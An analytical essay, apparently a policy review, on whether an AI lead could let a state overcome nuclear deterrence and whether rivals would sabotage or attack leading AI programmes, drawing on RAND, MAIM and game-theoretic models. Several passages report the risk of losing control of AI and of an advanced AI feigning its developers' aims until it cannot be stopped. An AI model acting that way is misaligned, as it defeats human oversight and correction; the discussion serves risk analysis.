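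A more practical weakness in the case for deterrence is that the defender may not have enough time to respond. Fearon's countermeasures depend on a government noticing the danger and acting early enough. It might disperse its launchers and isolate its computers within weeks, but building new submarines or designing warheads that can avoid a new defence would take years. Russia took more than three decades to turn the first work on manoeuvring gliders into a weapon in service. In discussing conventional forces, Fearon himself says it would help if the defender had time to build and adjust.

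The attacker would also need time. Detecting submarines throughout the ocean requires sensors across huge areas of sea, and a missile shield requires interceptors, launch sites and tests. Satellites could detect much of this work before it was finished. Small drones would be easier to hide, but they would have to reach every submarine and launcher, and some submarines would be thousands of kilometres from land. A cyberattack could come with almost no warning, but its effects are the most likely to be temporary.

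The danger would be greatest if the leader could prepare the whole attack before its rival understood what was happening, which would require very rapid production and almost complete secrecy. A country with a small nuclear force, few submarines at sea or old command systems would be more exposed than one with a large and varied force. Because China and North Korea have fewer long-range nuclear weapons than Russia, the same AI lead could threaten them first.

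### Keeping the advantage

Even a leader that could disarm its rivals would have to keep that ability. An AI model can be much easier to steal than a weapon. Its abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers a developer adjusts during training. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would fit on a small portable drive. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* expects foreign governments to steal the weights of leading models, removing much of the American advantage, unless companies are much better protected.

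Aschenbrenner shares this fear. Whoever stole an automated AI researcher could use it to speed up their own AI research, and might take fewer precautions than the country that built it. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China gets it first. The recommendation would make little sense if the first country to build AGI could be sure of keeping it to itself.

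Stealing a rival's AI model would not make a state the rival's equal. The state would still need enough chips to run many copies, and the stolen model would soon be out of date. But it could preserve deterrence if it was good enough to help the state protect its computers, find weaknesses in its own nuclear forces and improve its decoys.

If a government kept its best AI model secret, imitation would probably become harder because rivals could not train on the model's answers. But the government would also give up the income and experience that come from wide use, which help the leader's economy pull away in Sytsma's model.

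Sytsma also tests whether outside pressure could stop a leader that was already pulling away. The strongest policy he considers restricts the leader's computing power, slows its research and limits its investment in hardware. When the policy began after the leader had become five times as rich as the follower, it prevented a 100-fold gap in 93 per cent of the cases where a technological lead did not reinforce itself, but in only 12 per cent of the cases where it did. So if AI research accelerated itself, an economic advantage could be very hard to reverse. The model leaves out alliances, loss of control and theft that would reset the competition, all of which could change the result.

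Loss of control is the danger most specific to AI, because a bomb has no aims of its own. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a state that rushed into fully automated AI research would probably lose control of the AI it produced, because today's safeguards are unreliable, each generation of AI would help design the next, and nobody could safely run large-scale tests of the later stages. They compare this with the first atomic test, for which Arthur Compton, one of the scientists in charge, would accept at most a three-in-a-million risk of igniting the atmosphere. They fear that governments in an AI race would accept a risk of losing control of more than one in ten.

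*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* adds that an advanced AI might pretend to share its developers' aims until it was too late to stop it. Other researchers are more optimistic about controlling such systems, and nobody has built one. But even a modest risk affects the leader's strategy, because a state that is four months ahead can spend at most four months on safety checks before an equally fast rival that skips them catches up. Moving faster may widen the state's lead, but it will then know less about what it has built.

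A leader could reduce this risk by using weaker AI to pursue one particular military capability, instead of building a superintelligence and asking it what to do. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests this might be much safer. But weaker AI would be less likely to find a way around nuclear deterrence.

Weisiger doubts that even a reliable nuclear monopoly would bring victory in everyday disputes, since nuclear powers have often struggled against countries without nuclear weapons. But a state with a lead in superintelligent AI might have robots to occupy a country and surveillance to control it, which earlier powers lacked.

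### How well supported each step is

The best-supported step in the argument is that a large technological lead can give a state overwhelming conventional military superiority. This has happened before, including in the 1991 Gulf War, but only once the weapons existed in large numbers and soldiers knew how to use them. There is less evidence that AI will produce such superiority within months.

The claim that AI can widen its developer's lead by doing AI research has partial support. AI already does some of this research, but Anthropic's finding shows no sign yet of the sustained acceleration the claim depends on. Such an acceleration could begin only when AI can do almost all of the work, so its absence today is weak evidence that it will not happen later.

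It is harder to judge whether an advantage would last. Rivals have a good chance of closing a lead of a few months through theft and imitation, but they are much less likely to catch a leader whose progress is already accelerating. The leader could also lose its advantage at any point by losing control of its AI, which becomes more likely the more it hurries.

The least supported step in the argument for a strategic monopoly is that AI would let a country defeat a large, well-protected nuclear force. This would require near-perfect performance in an operation that nobody can test, against an opponent with many ways to hide its weapons. Without that ability, a country could still use AI to become much richer and stronger than the rest, but it could not safely force another nuclear power to give up its independence.

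## Whether rivals would attack or sabotage a leading AI programme

A government that fears a rival's AI can act before it has proof that the AI will lead to a strategic monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that great powers will disable any rival's unilateral attempt to build superintelligence, and that knowing this will deter anyone from trying. They call the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

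"Superintelligence Strategy" claims that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) already describes how the world works, because large AI projects are easier to disrupt than to protect. It also argues that governments should strengthen MAIM. A critic could accept that states will sabotage one another and still think MAIM is a terrible basis for policy.

Delaney breaks the prediction into three steps, with the United States as the leader and China as the rival, and estimates how likely each is if the earlier ones have happened:

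- China comes to expect that it will lose almost all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 per cent).
- China sabotages or attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months (60 per cent).
- The United States backs down because it does not want to risk a world war (60 per cent).

By one analyst's judgement, the chance of all three is about 25 per cent. The chance of serious sabotage is 42 per cent, and the chance that it happens and the United States refuses to back down is 17 per cent. The worrying implication is that for every three cases in which sabotage restrained the United States, there would be about two in which it led to a confrontation instead.

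### Whether China would see the danger

China would have reason to fear an American superintelligence even if it trusted American intentions, because the United States might lose control of it. China would also have to recognise the danger in time to attack or sabotage the programme. Delaney thinks this is most likely if the transition to superintelligence takes months to years. If AI improved much faster, China might notice too late, and if it improved much more slowly, the United States might never gain a decisive advantage.

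In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts that there will be any such moment to notice. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields, with years between many discoveries and their practical use. If he is right, no single advance would let the United States dominate China. Small advances could still add up to a shift that China would have fought to prevent if it had come all at once, but a slow shift would leave time to bargain.

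A foreign government can easily see some signs of progress. Satellites can photograph data centres and power stations, and companies boast about how many chips they buy. A better training method, or an AI that has begun to do most of a laboratory's research, gives no such visible sign. Delaney expects Chinese spies to learn about much of this anyway, because American companies are unlikely to keep them out. But he thinks predicting what an unprecedented technology will do is far harder than finding out what a laboratory is working on.

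*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND critique of MAIM, was published in the same month as the original paper. As Mazarr restates the argument, intelligence about a rival's AI is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if real dangers were rare. Suppose an American project is about to produce a decisive advantage in one year out of 20, and Chinese intelligence raises the alarm in 90 per cent of those years but also in 10 per cent of the others. About two-thirds of its alarms would then be false.

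The critics add that there is no obvious threshold for an attack. AI that improves itself is the usual candidate, but AI already does some AI research, and its share can grow without a clear break. The United States could also expand its data centres and training runs a little at a time, so that no single step seemed worth fighting over.

Delaney sets out two replies that defenders of MAIM have. First, a threat can deter without a precise limit. Russia does not know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it would probably be more aggressive if it knew that nobody would ever shoot. Second, China could reveal its limits gradually by starting with minor sabotage, which would give the United States time to negotiate.

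The comparison with aircraft is weaker than it looks, because Russia and NATO agree on where the borders are, while the two sides in an AI race might not agree on whether anyone had approached a limit. Gradual escalation is a better answer, but it works only if the United States recognises the sabotage, connects it to a particular project and has time to respond before China feels it must do something worse.

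### Whether sabotage would work

Delaney lists actions China might take, up to nuclear attacks on infrastructure, but he thinks China is much less likely to choose the more severe ones.

Mazarr and his co-authors argue that the threat is not credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Delaney answers that computing power is currently concentrated in relatively few places. An attacker might not need to destroy much of it either. If the American government believed, even wrongly, that someone had tampered with its best models, it might not trust them with military work.

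How much damage an attacker needs to do depends on how far behind it is. Most estimates put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones, so a six-month delay could remove most or all of the American lead. The United States could then pull ahead again, and China would have to repeat the attack against a more alert opponent, which might have moved its work underground or spread it over many sites. But those precautions would take time and money, and China could use the time to catch up.

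The threat of sabotage might even encourage a state to race. Mazarr points out that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it might be able to block every later attack. A leading state that believed this would have good reason to hide its progress and hurry while it was still vulnerable, which is the opposite of what MAIM is supposed to achieve.

Covert sabotage is less likely to provoke retaliation, but it is a poor way to send a warning, because a company whose training run fails may blame its own engineers. If it suspects sabotage, its government still has to work out who was responsible. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants had to advise the American president after rogue AI agents carried out a global cyberattack. They preferred very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue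 AI. In a real crisis, the United States might therefore retaliate against China for an attack that China had not carried out.

### Whether the leader would back down

Delaney expects the United States to prefer a settlement to a major war. The American public wants to avoid nuclear war and has shown little interest in dominating the world. Most American aims are also compatible with China's survival as a great power. A president could present a slowdown as a response to the country's own safety concerns, which would make it less humiliating.

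China would probably have to accept limits too. If it sabotaged American projects while expanding its own, the United States would have little reason to stop. American leaders might also mistake the threat for a bluff, because China has issued many "final warnings" that led to little. Or they might believe it but refuse to give in for fear of looking weak.

Mazarr's most serious objection is to the analogy with the Cold War. A government with a secure second strike can wait if it suspects an attack, whereas under MAIM a state protects itself by striking before its rival succeeds, and may lose the ability to strike if it waits too long. Rehman and colleagues warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other obsessively and may act on a mistake.

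Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments reduce this danger by agreeing on which forms of sabotage count as more serious than others, building data centres far from cities, and letting others inspect their projects. Delaney adds that supporters of MAIM should not want AI companies to adopt the highest level of computer security, since a rival that can see into a project and disrupt it with a cyberattack has less need for missiles. Persuading people to accept this would be very hard, because the weaknesses that let China interfere with a model could also let China or a criminal group steal it.

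Whether a government should want MAIM to succeed depends partly on what it fears most. Delaney compares a nuclear war, a negotiated slowdown and an American race without interference. Someone who thinks researchers need many more years to make superintelligence safe may accept some risk of war to gain that time, but not if they see nuclear war as the main danger.

### RAND's framework for preventive attack

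Burdette and Demelash ask a broader question than whether MAIM will work. Their framework, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes from a later RAND version, has four variables:

- the expected shift in the balance of power, including its size and speed and how long it would last
- how effective an attack would be at preventing the shift
- how much the attack would cost
- how inevitable a conflict with the rival seems, where "conflict" includes extreme demands from a stronger rival as well as war.

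A simple calculation shows how these variables interact. Let *L* be what a state would lose if a much stronger rival turned on it, *v* the chance that this will happen, *e* the share of the danger that an attack would remove, and *c* the expected cost of attacking. The state gains from an attack if

*e* × *v* × *L* > *c*

Suppose *L* is 100, *v* is 20 per cent and missile strikes would remove half the danger. The strikes are then worth 10. If they carry a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear war whose harm would be 150, their expected harm is 15, so the state does not attack. If it believed *v* was 50 per cent, the strikes would be worth 25 and it would attack.

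Suppose the state could instead use covert sabotage to remove only a tenth of the danger, at an expected loss of 1. With *v* at 20 per cent, the sabotage is worth 2, so the same government that rejects missile strikes would choose sabotage. Much of the disagreement about whether rivals "would attack" comes from treating missile strikes and sabotage as a single decision.

The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps the 2025 working paper's findings that war is unlikely, and that it is more likely to be fought to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The earlier abstract compared the likelihood of preventive "war" in these two situations, while the later one compares the likelihood of preventive "attacks". The new comparison covers more of what states might do, because a limited attack need not become a war.

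On this calculation, a leader may be more willing to attack than a state that is behind, because having AGI could raise the leader's estimate of *v*, and better weapons could raise *e* and lower *c*.

According to the RAND passages that Clark quotes, the risk of attack is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to come quickly and the first country's advantage to last. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that is behind has more time to catch up and less reason to attack.

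Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, warns that advisers who tell leaders how powerful AI might become could help them prepare for it, but could also convince them that they must not let a rival develop it first. He still thinks most people would consider it crazy to withhold this from leaders.

RAND suggests making an attack less likely to succeed by spreading AI development over several well-protected data centres with spare capacity. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend that the United States build a more resilient AI industry and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, rather than concentrate on winning the race or slowing it down. This approach protects the country whoever leads, but a rival that watched the United States move its AI underground might conclude that it had to act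 before the work was finished. Tirpitz similarly feared that Britain would attack the German fleet before it was ready.

### When the case for racing is a case for attack

People who want the United States to race to superintelligence usually argue that the first country to build it will gain a decisive military advantage, and that the United States cannot let China be first. Katzke and Futerman reply that if Chinese leaders are rational and believe the same thing, they cannot let the United States be first either, so the race gives them a reason to attack.

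They see only three ways to avoid this danger. China might not realise how important superintelligence is, but the case for racing assumes that states do realise it. The United States might develop it in secret, but the project would probably be too large to hide. Or China might believe it could win, but then the race would have to be close, and the United States could not be sure of winning.

A nuclear-armed country would still retaliate against a large attack, but Katzke and Futerman argue that China might expect a limited one not to escalate, since neither side would want a nuclear war. If an attack on data centres or chip factories could remove the American lead, China might prefer some risk of escalation to permanent insecurity. Katzke and Futerman also point out that advocates of racing make the threat from an American lead more believable. Dario Amodei, for example, has hoped that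 democracies could turn their lead into an "eternal 1991".

Their argument works against anyone who accepts both assumptions, but it does not show how likely an attack is. A rational rival would also consider alternatives such as stealing the leading model or protecting its own nuclear forces. If superintelligence could not overcome nuclear deterrence, as Fearon argues, China would have much less reason to risk an attack. The third exception also describes the present fairly well, because China is only a few months behind and can reasonably hope to catch up without attacking.

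Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are more doubtful that preventive war would follow. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might fail to stop a programme. Rendall et al. find it hard to imagine either the United States or China striking the other's data centres, because that would mean attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless.

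But Rendall and colleagues do not rule out an attack. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States risked nuclear war to stop a change in the balance of power, and they think a state might do so again if its rival's AI was clearly improving itself very fast. The comparison also supports their doubts that a state would attack. Kennedy had photographs of the missiles to show the world, but a government that wanted to justify attacking an AI laboratory would have much more trouble showing what it feared.

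They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. An AI race would raise the stakes there and could make a crisis more likely to become a war. Such a war might do enormous damage to AI development even if neither government started it for that purpose.

### Ambiguity and belief

Whether a state attacks may depend on whether it believes a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage. In the collection from Perry World House and RAND, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger comes from a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when governments do not know what their rivals can do or intend. She thinks a faster, more open race could be safer than a slow one because states would sooner share an understanding of the technology and its risks.

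Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks speed is itself a danger. Competition already encourages companies to neglect safety and security, and he expects the consequences to get worse as AI becomes more capable. Competition may also discourage the openness that Kreps's argument depends on, since a company or government that fears losing its lead has less reason to reveal what it has built.

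The RAND political scientist Karl Mueller places more weight on what leaders believe than on what AI can do. A government could attack because it thought its rival would soon be capable of a disarming strike, even though such a strike might be technically impossible. On this view, mistaken confidence can make a government dangerous even when it feels no uncertainty.

Kreps's remedy of greater openness depends on AGI being less threatening than people fear. Openness helps if the truth is reassuring, as it was with the missile gap, but not if it reveals that the United States really is a few months from a decisive advantage. If Mueller is right, even good evidence that the truth is reassuring might not be enough, because leaders may not believe it.

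Rendall and colleagues describe another source of mistaken beliefs. Governments cannot count AI capability as they count missiles, so two rivals could each expect to win a war between them. One might also enter a crisis without knowing that the other had broken into its computer systems. It would then overestimate its own strength, and its rival could not correct the mistake without revealing the breach and losing the advantage.

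Mueller sorts the ways of averting an attack into protection, threats of retaliation, and reassurance. Threats of retaliation work well against a large missile strike, because everyone would know who launched it, but much less well against sabotage that the victim cannot trace.

### What the race looks like as a game

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses a simple model to study why countries might race even if both would be better off going slowly. Two countries each choose either a normal pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety, without knowing the other's choice. Exactly one then develops AGI and receives a payoff of *A*, while the other receives *B* from adopting the technology later. Accelerating makes a country more likely to be first, but also makes its AGI riskier.

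Suppose *A* is 10 and *B* is 4. If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, it has an 80 per cent chance. An AGI developed at the accelerated pace causes the same expected damage to both countries.

| Choices | Damage of 2 | Damage of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the normal pace | 7 each | 7 each |
| Only one accelerates | 7.2 for it, 3.6 for the other | 5.6 for it, 2 for the other |
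| Both accelerate | 5 each | 3 each |

When the damage is 2, each country does better by accelerating, no matter what the other does. Both therefore accelerate and get 5 each, although they would have got 7 each if both had gone slowly. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a promise to go slowly is worthless unless someone enforces it.

When the damage is 4, a country prefers to go slowly if it expects its rival to do the same, but it will accelerate if it expects its rival to accelerate. Katzke and Futerman think the race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma" of this kind because they consider the shared dangers so large. An agreement would then be easier to keep, provided each side could check what the other was doing. If the damage in this example were above 9, neither country would accelerate, whatever it expected its rival to do.

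This matches Abraham and colleagues' general result that countries race when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk. When the risk is greater, they may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable.

The model assumes that *B* is positive, so the second country still benefits from AGI. A government that expects to be at its rival's mercy would see coming second as a loss. With *B* at 4, a country in the example would accelerate against a slower rival only if the damage was below 2.25. With *B* at −10, that threshold would rise to 7.5. So the more a government fears its rival's victory, the greater the danger it will accept from its own AI.

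Abraham and colleagues let each country choose how fast to develop AI but give it no way to attack. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds sabotage to a game between the United States and China. Cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, so both do. The incentives to compete get stronger when Root adds AI-designed "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or the possibility of a preemptive strike. In other games, repeated rounds often help players cooperate, because they can punish a cheat in the next round. That works less well if one breakthrough could decide the contest and leave nobody able to punish the winner.

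Root also finds that cooperation becomes possible once the model includes dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse or loss of control. This agrees with the example above, where greater shared damage turned a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. These models show what follows from a set of payoffs, but not which payoffs American and Chinese leaders have in mind.

### How China has behaved

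Chinese leaders' words and actions suggest that they do not yet see an American lead in AI as a threat to their country's survival. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's Politburo that China had to recognise its gaps in AI and become more self-reliant. That July Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a new international organisation to govern it. Both men treated the American lead as a problem to solve by catching up and through diplomacy.

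According to Mazarr, most reports on Chinese official opinion agree that Chinese experts expect a long competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model, and that they think free, open models will win China influence abroad. Delaney adds that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

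Public statements are limited evidence, because a government that planned sabotage would not announce it. Stalin dismissed the atomic bomb in public while spending enormous sums to get one. But China's refusal of many American H200 chips supports its public statements, because a government that expected to lose its independence within a year or two would probably have taken them.

This restraint could end if Chinese leaders changed their minds about the technology. Americans are already considering what they would do in China's position, and CNAS advises preparing to steal a Chinese AGI. Great powers spy all the time, and a rival that had stolen the technology would have less need to destroy it.

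Data centres have already become targets in war. In March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Amazon reported that drones had damaged its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. This shows that cheap weapons can damage expensive data centres, but not that states will start wars to stop AI. Iran was already under attack and had little left to lose by hitting commercial targets in neighbouring countries.

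An attack on American AI could begin in a similar way. Delaney thinks strikes on American data centres would seem much less outlandish if China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan. China would then only have to decide whether slowing American AI was worth escalating a war it was already fighting.

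## How a leading state can make its lead tolerable

A leading state can protect its AI programme against attack and also try to give its rivals less reason to attack. To do that, it would have to persuade them that it will leave them alone even when they can no longer resist it. This is the leader's side of the commitment problem. Patell and Guest propose a promise not to threaten rivals' survival, which would still let the United States keep its lead and grow rich from it.

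### Promising on behalf of a stronger government

Patell and Guest identify two difficulties. One, the "power shift problem", is that the promise has to hold after the United States has become far stronger, when today's penalties may no longer hurt. A fine of $1 trillion would be about 3 per cent of the present American economy, but about 0.3 per cent if AI made the economy ten times as large.

The "type shift problem" is that the leader's aims may change. A president who sincerely wants to leave China alone may lose the next election, or may come to want more as more becomes possible. Proof of good intentions today therefore does little to reassure China, which worries about a later government with much more power.

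### Four costly signals

A government can make a promise more believable by attaching a cost to it. Patell and Guest use a classification by the political scientist Kai Quek, based on when the government bears the cost and whether its later behaviour changes the amount. Suppose China cannot tell whether it faces an aggressive American government, which would value dominating China at 50, or a restrained one, which would value it at nothing. A preventive war would cost either government 20.

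"Tying hands" means that a government accepts a penalty it will suffer only if it breaks its promise. Governments usually do this by making a public pledge, which voters and other countries can hold them to. In the example, the aggressive government would keep its pledge only if the penalty for breaking it were at least 50. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if the United States gained from it. Other countries normally punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate later, and a dominant state might no longer need their cooperation.

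Congress could make a first strike harder to order by insisting on a say beforehand, but the law would need careful wording. A 2014 war powers bill covered only combat by members of the armed forces that lasted more than a week or that the president expected to last that long. An attack with AI-designed weapons might involve no soldiers and be over in a day.

Sunk costs are those a government pays at once, whatever it does afterwards, such as funding for research on making AI models respect other countries' sovereignty. In the example, a restrained government would pay up to 20 to avoid a war, while an aggressive one would pay up to 70 because peace would also give it the chance to dominate. Any cost high enough to deter the aggressive government would also deter the restrained one, so the spending doesn't show China which kind of government it faces. Installment costs, such as the upkeep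 of a military base abroad, fall due later but have the same flaw, because an aggressive government can keep paying until it is ready to act.

Reducible costs are those a government incurs now and recovers if it behaves well. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could destroy the chips. They consider this one of the more promising signals, because it does not depend on angry voters or offended allies. But the chips would have to be worth more to the United States than domination, and a government strong enough to dominate China might be able to seize them first. American policy is also moving away from putting chips abroad. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) quotes President Trump as saying on 20 November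 that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad.

### Removing the option to dominate

A leading state could avoid the problem of incentives by making itself unable to dominate others. Patell and Guest call this a "foreclosure guarantee". For example, American companies might build AI models that cannot design weapons for a disarming strike, or that refuse to.

Nobody yet knows how to build a model that reliably refuses forbidden requests, since users keep finding ways around the restrictions on existing models. China would also have to check that known models followed the rule and that no secret data centre held one that did not. Even a model that followed the rule might make a harmless-looking discovery that somebody else turned into a weapon, or help develop a successor that was not bound by it. A ban broad enough to prevent this would rule out much useful research.

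In 1987 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed another version, "active shields", which are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Such a weapon has to detect attacks correctly, even though its owner might fake one to unlock it and the enemy might hide a real one to keep it locked. Patell and Guest think a geographical limit would be more practical, because a missile that disables itself over foreign territory only has to determine its location. The rival would still need to know that nobody had removed the lock and that the leader had few weapons without one.

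The leader could also arrange for its own key assets, such as military data centres, to shut down automatically if it struck first. Patell and Guest find a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Any party could report a serious violation, and United Nations sanctions would then return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure to restore the sanctions in 2025. But governments stronger than Iran enforced them, and no government would be stronger than a state with a decisive advantage.

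### Reassuring a rival that is unsure

All these objections assume the rival is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and that it wants to exploit that advantage. Patell and Guest's most useful finding is that reassurance becomes much easier if the rival doubts that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will gain it, or that the United States would use it to destroy others.

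In the earlier example of a government considering missile strikes, an attack was worth its risks only if the chance of later harm from its rival was above 30 per cent. Suppose China thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 70 per cent chance that the United States would then get it, and an 80 per cent chance that the United States would then use it against China. The chance of harm is about 34 per cent, so China attacks. If American promises lower the chance of use from 80 to 70 per cent, the chance of harm falls to about 29 per cent and China does not attack. If China were certain that the advantage was possible and that the United States would get it, the promises would have to lower the chance of use from 80 to below 30 per cent to prevent an attack.

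Even weak signals can matter if the rival is close to the limit of what it will tolerate. If the rival expects to catch up, the signals need not be permanent. But some could do harm. Patell and Guest suggest tighter congressional oversight of secret weapons programmes, but admit that new rules for AI-designed weapons might convince a rival that such weapons were coming.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States faced this problem in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs and offered to give them up. Dean Acheson of the State Department chaired a committee on international control of atomic energy. David Lilienthal led its technical advisers, who included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The government published their report in March.

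The Acheson-Lilienthal report argued that a treaty banning bombs would fail if it relied on inspecting national plants. The same plants could make fuel for power stations or material for weapons, so inspectors would have to judge a government's intentions. The report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority to own the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that could make bomb material. Any country found with its own plant would be breaking the rules, whatever it said the plant was for. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that a government that seized those on its territory would soon face others with similar plants. This arrangement would reduce what a government could gain by breaking its promise, whereas most of Patell and Guest's signals make breaking a promise more damaging to the state that made it.

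President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Baruch kept the proposed international authority but added swift punishment for violators, which no country could veto. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a plan that put disarmament before international control, reversing the American order.

| | Baruch's plan | Gromyko's plan |
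|---|---|---|
| Start | International survey of uranium and thorium, then inspection and control | Treaty banning the production and use of atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Production ends and the bombs go once control is working | Destruction within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Punishing violators | International, with no veto | National laws, with the Security Council veto intact |

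Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory while the United States kept its bombs and its knowledge of how to make them. If the United States had stopped halfway, the Soviet Union could not have taken back what inspectors had learned, including the location of industries that American bombers might attack. The Soviet government also expected the United States and its friends to control the authority, and the veto was its main protection in the United Nations, where it usually lost votes.

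American conduct that summer did not help. The navy tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in July, and on 1 August Truman signed a law that forbade sharing atomic secrets even with allies. But Stalin's desire for his own bomb was probably the bigger obstacle. His crash programme was ten months old when Baruch spoke. The United Nations commission approved the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council.

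A different order would only have shifted the risk. If the United States had destroyed its bombs first, it would have lost its only protection against a secret Soviet programme, though its scientists could have built more. Smaller steps, such as exchanging a few bombs for access to one region at a time, would have limited what either side could lose at each stage. But Soviet secrecy could not easily be traded in small parts, because finding a single hidden plant would have exposed much of the programme at once. A slow exchange would also have given that programme time to succeed.

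The Soviet Union later made some concessions. In 1947 it offered periodic inspections of declared plants, and in 1948 it proposed that the ban and the controls take effect together. The United States still insisted on international ownership, which Moscow still rejected, so the dispute was never only about whether the ban or the controls came first. The historian Barton Bernstein concluded that neither government would take the risks the other required. It is hard to find a sequence Stalin would have accepted, because every workable one ended with the Soviet Union unable to build a bomb and the United States still knowing how.

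An earlier American offer did succeed. In 1921 the United States was building a fleet that might have overtaken Britain's and left Japan's far behind. It offered to scrap 30 of its battleships and battlecruisers, finished and unfinished, if Britain and Japan made cuts too. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 fixed the American, British and Japanese battle fleets at a ratio of 5:5:3. The United States also promised not to strengthen its bases in Guam and the Philippines, which made it harder for its navy to attack Japan. Each navy could count the others' battleships, and a government that cheated would have needed years to build more. The limits lasted until Japan left the system in 1936.

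### Proposals for AI

AI resembles uranium more than battleships in this respect. In the collection from Perry World House and RAND, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place it in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses are often identical and closely connected. Inspectors would have to look deep into each country's military and commercial secrets to verify limits on military AI. Vaynman and Andrew Coe argued in 2020 that, in arms control generally, monitoring thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal enough to help an attacker.

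Vaynman and Volpe would therefore make military uses of AI easier to recognise, through separate hardware, verifiable watermarks or particular safety procedures, rather than change AI itself. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would enforce the standards, and companies that joined would get access to government contracts and valuable markets. This might make ordinary military AI easier to identify. It would help much less if the danger came from a civilian model that could do military research, since the model would carry no military label until somebody used it for that purpose.

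Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy, which relies on resilience and defences, requires less trust because China would not have to believe any American promise. But China might not feel safer, because some of the same capabilities could protect the United States while it attacked.

Mazarr would combine resilience with promises. The United States and China would formally pledge not to attack each other's AI programmes, and would cooperate against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Each would also keep investing in AI so as not to fall decisively behind. This pledge would protect AI laboratories from attack, whereas Patell and Guest's would protect countries from whatever the laboratories produce. A state that feared an American superintelligence would be foolish to accept Mazarr's pledge without Patell and Guest's. Mazarr is less worried about this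 because he expects progress to be gradual, but if he is wrong, his plan would reassure China least when it was most afraid.

All three proposals let AI development continue at full speed. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the leading developers to slow down. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. Trump replied that the United States could not let China take the lead, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).

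Amodei's concern was safety, but slowing down would also give rivals more time to adapt and less reason to panic. But with Chinese models only months behind, a long American pause would give China the lead unless China paused too. Outside evaluators are easier to accept because they need not slow development. Sputnik reports that six American companies have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of December and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. These auditors might reassure Americans, but China would have little reason to rely on them unless it had some say in who they were and what they published.

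### The talks between the United States and China

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, but so far they have agreed on very little that either could check. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September 2026 that the two governments had held their first AI dialogue during trade negotiations. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) notes that Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails at the time.

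After President Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets their statements side by side. They are worded almost identically, except that the American one uses "super intelligence" throughout, which is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

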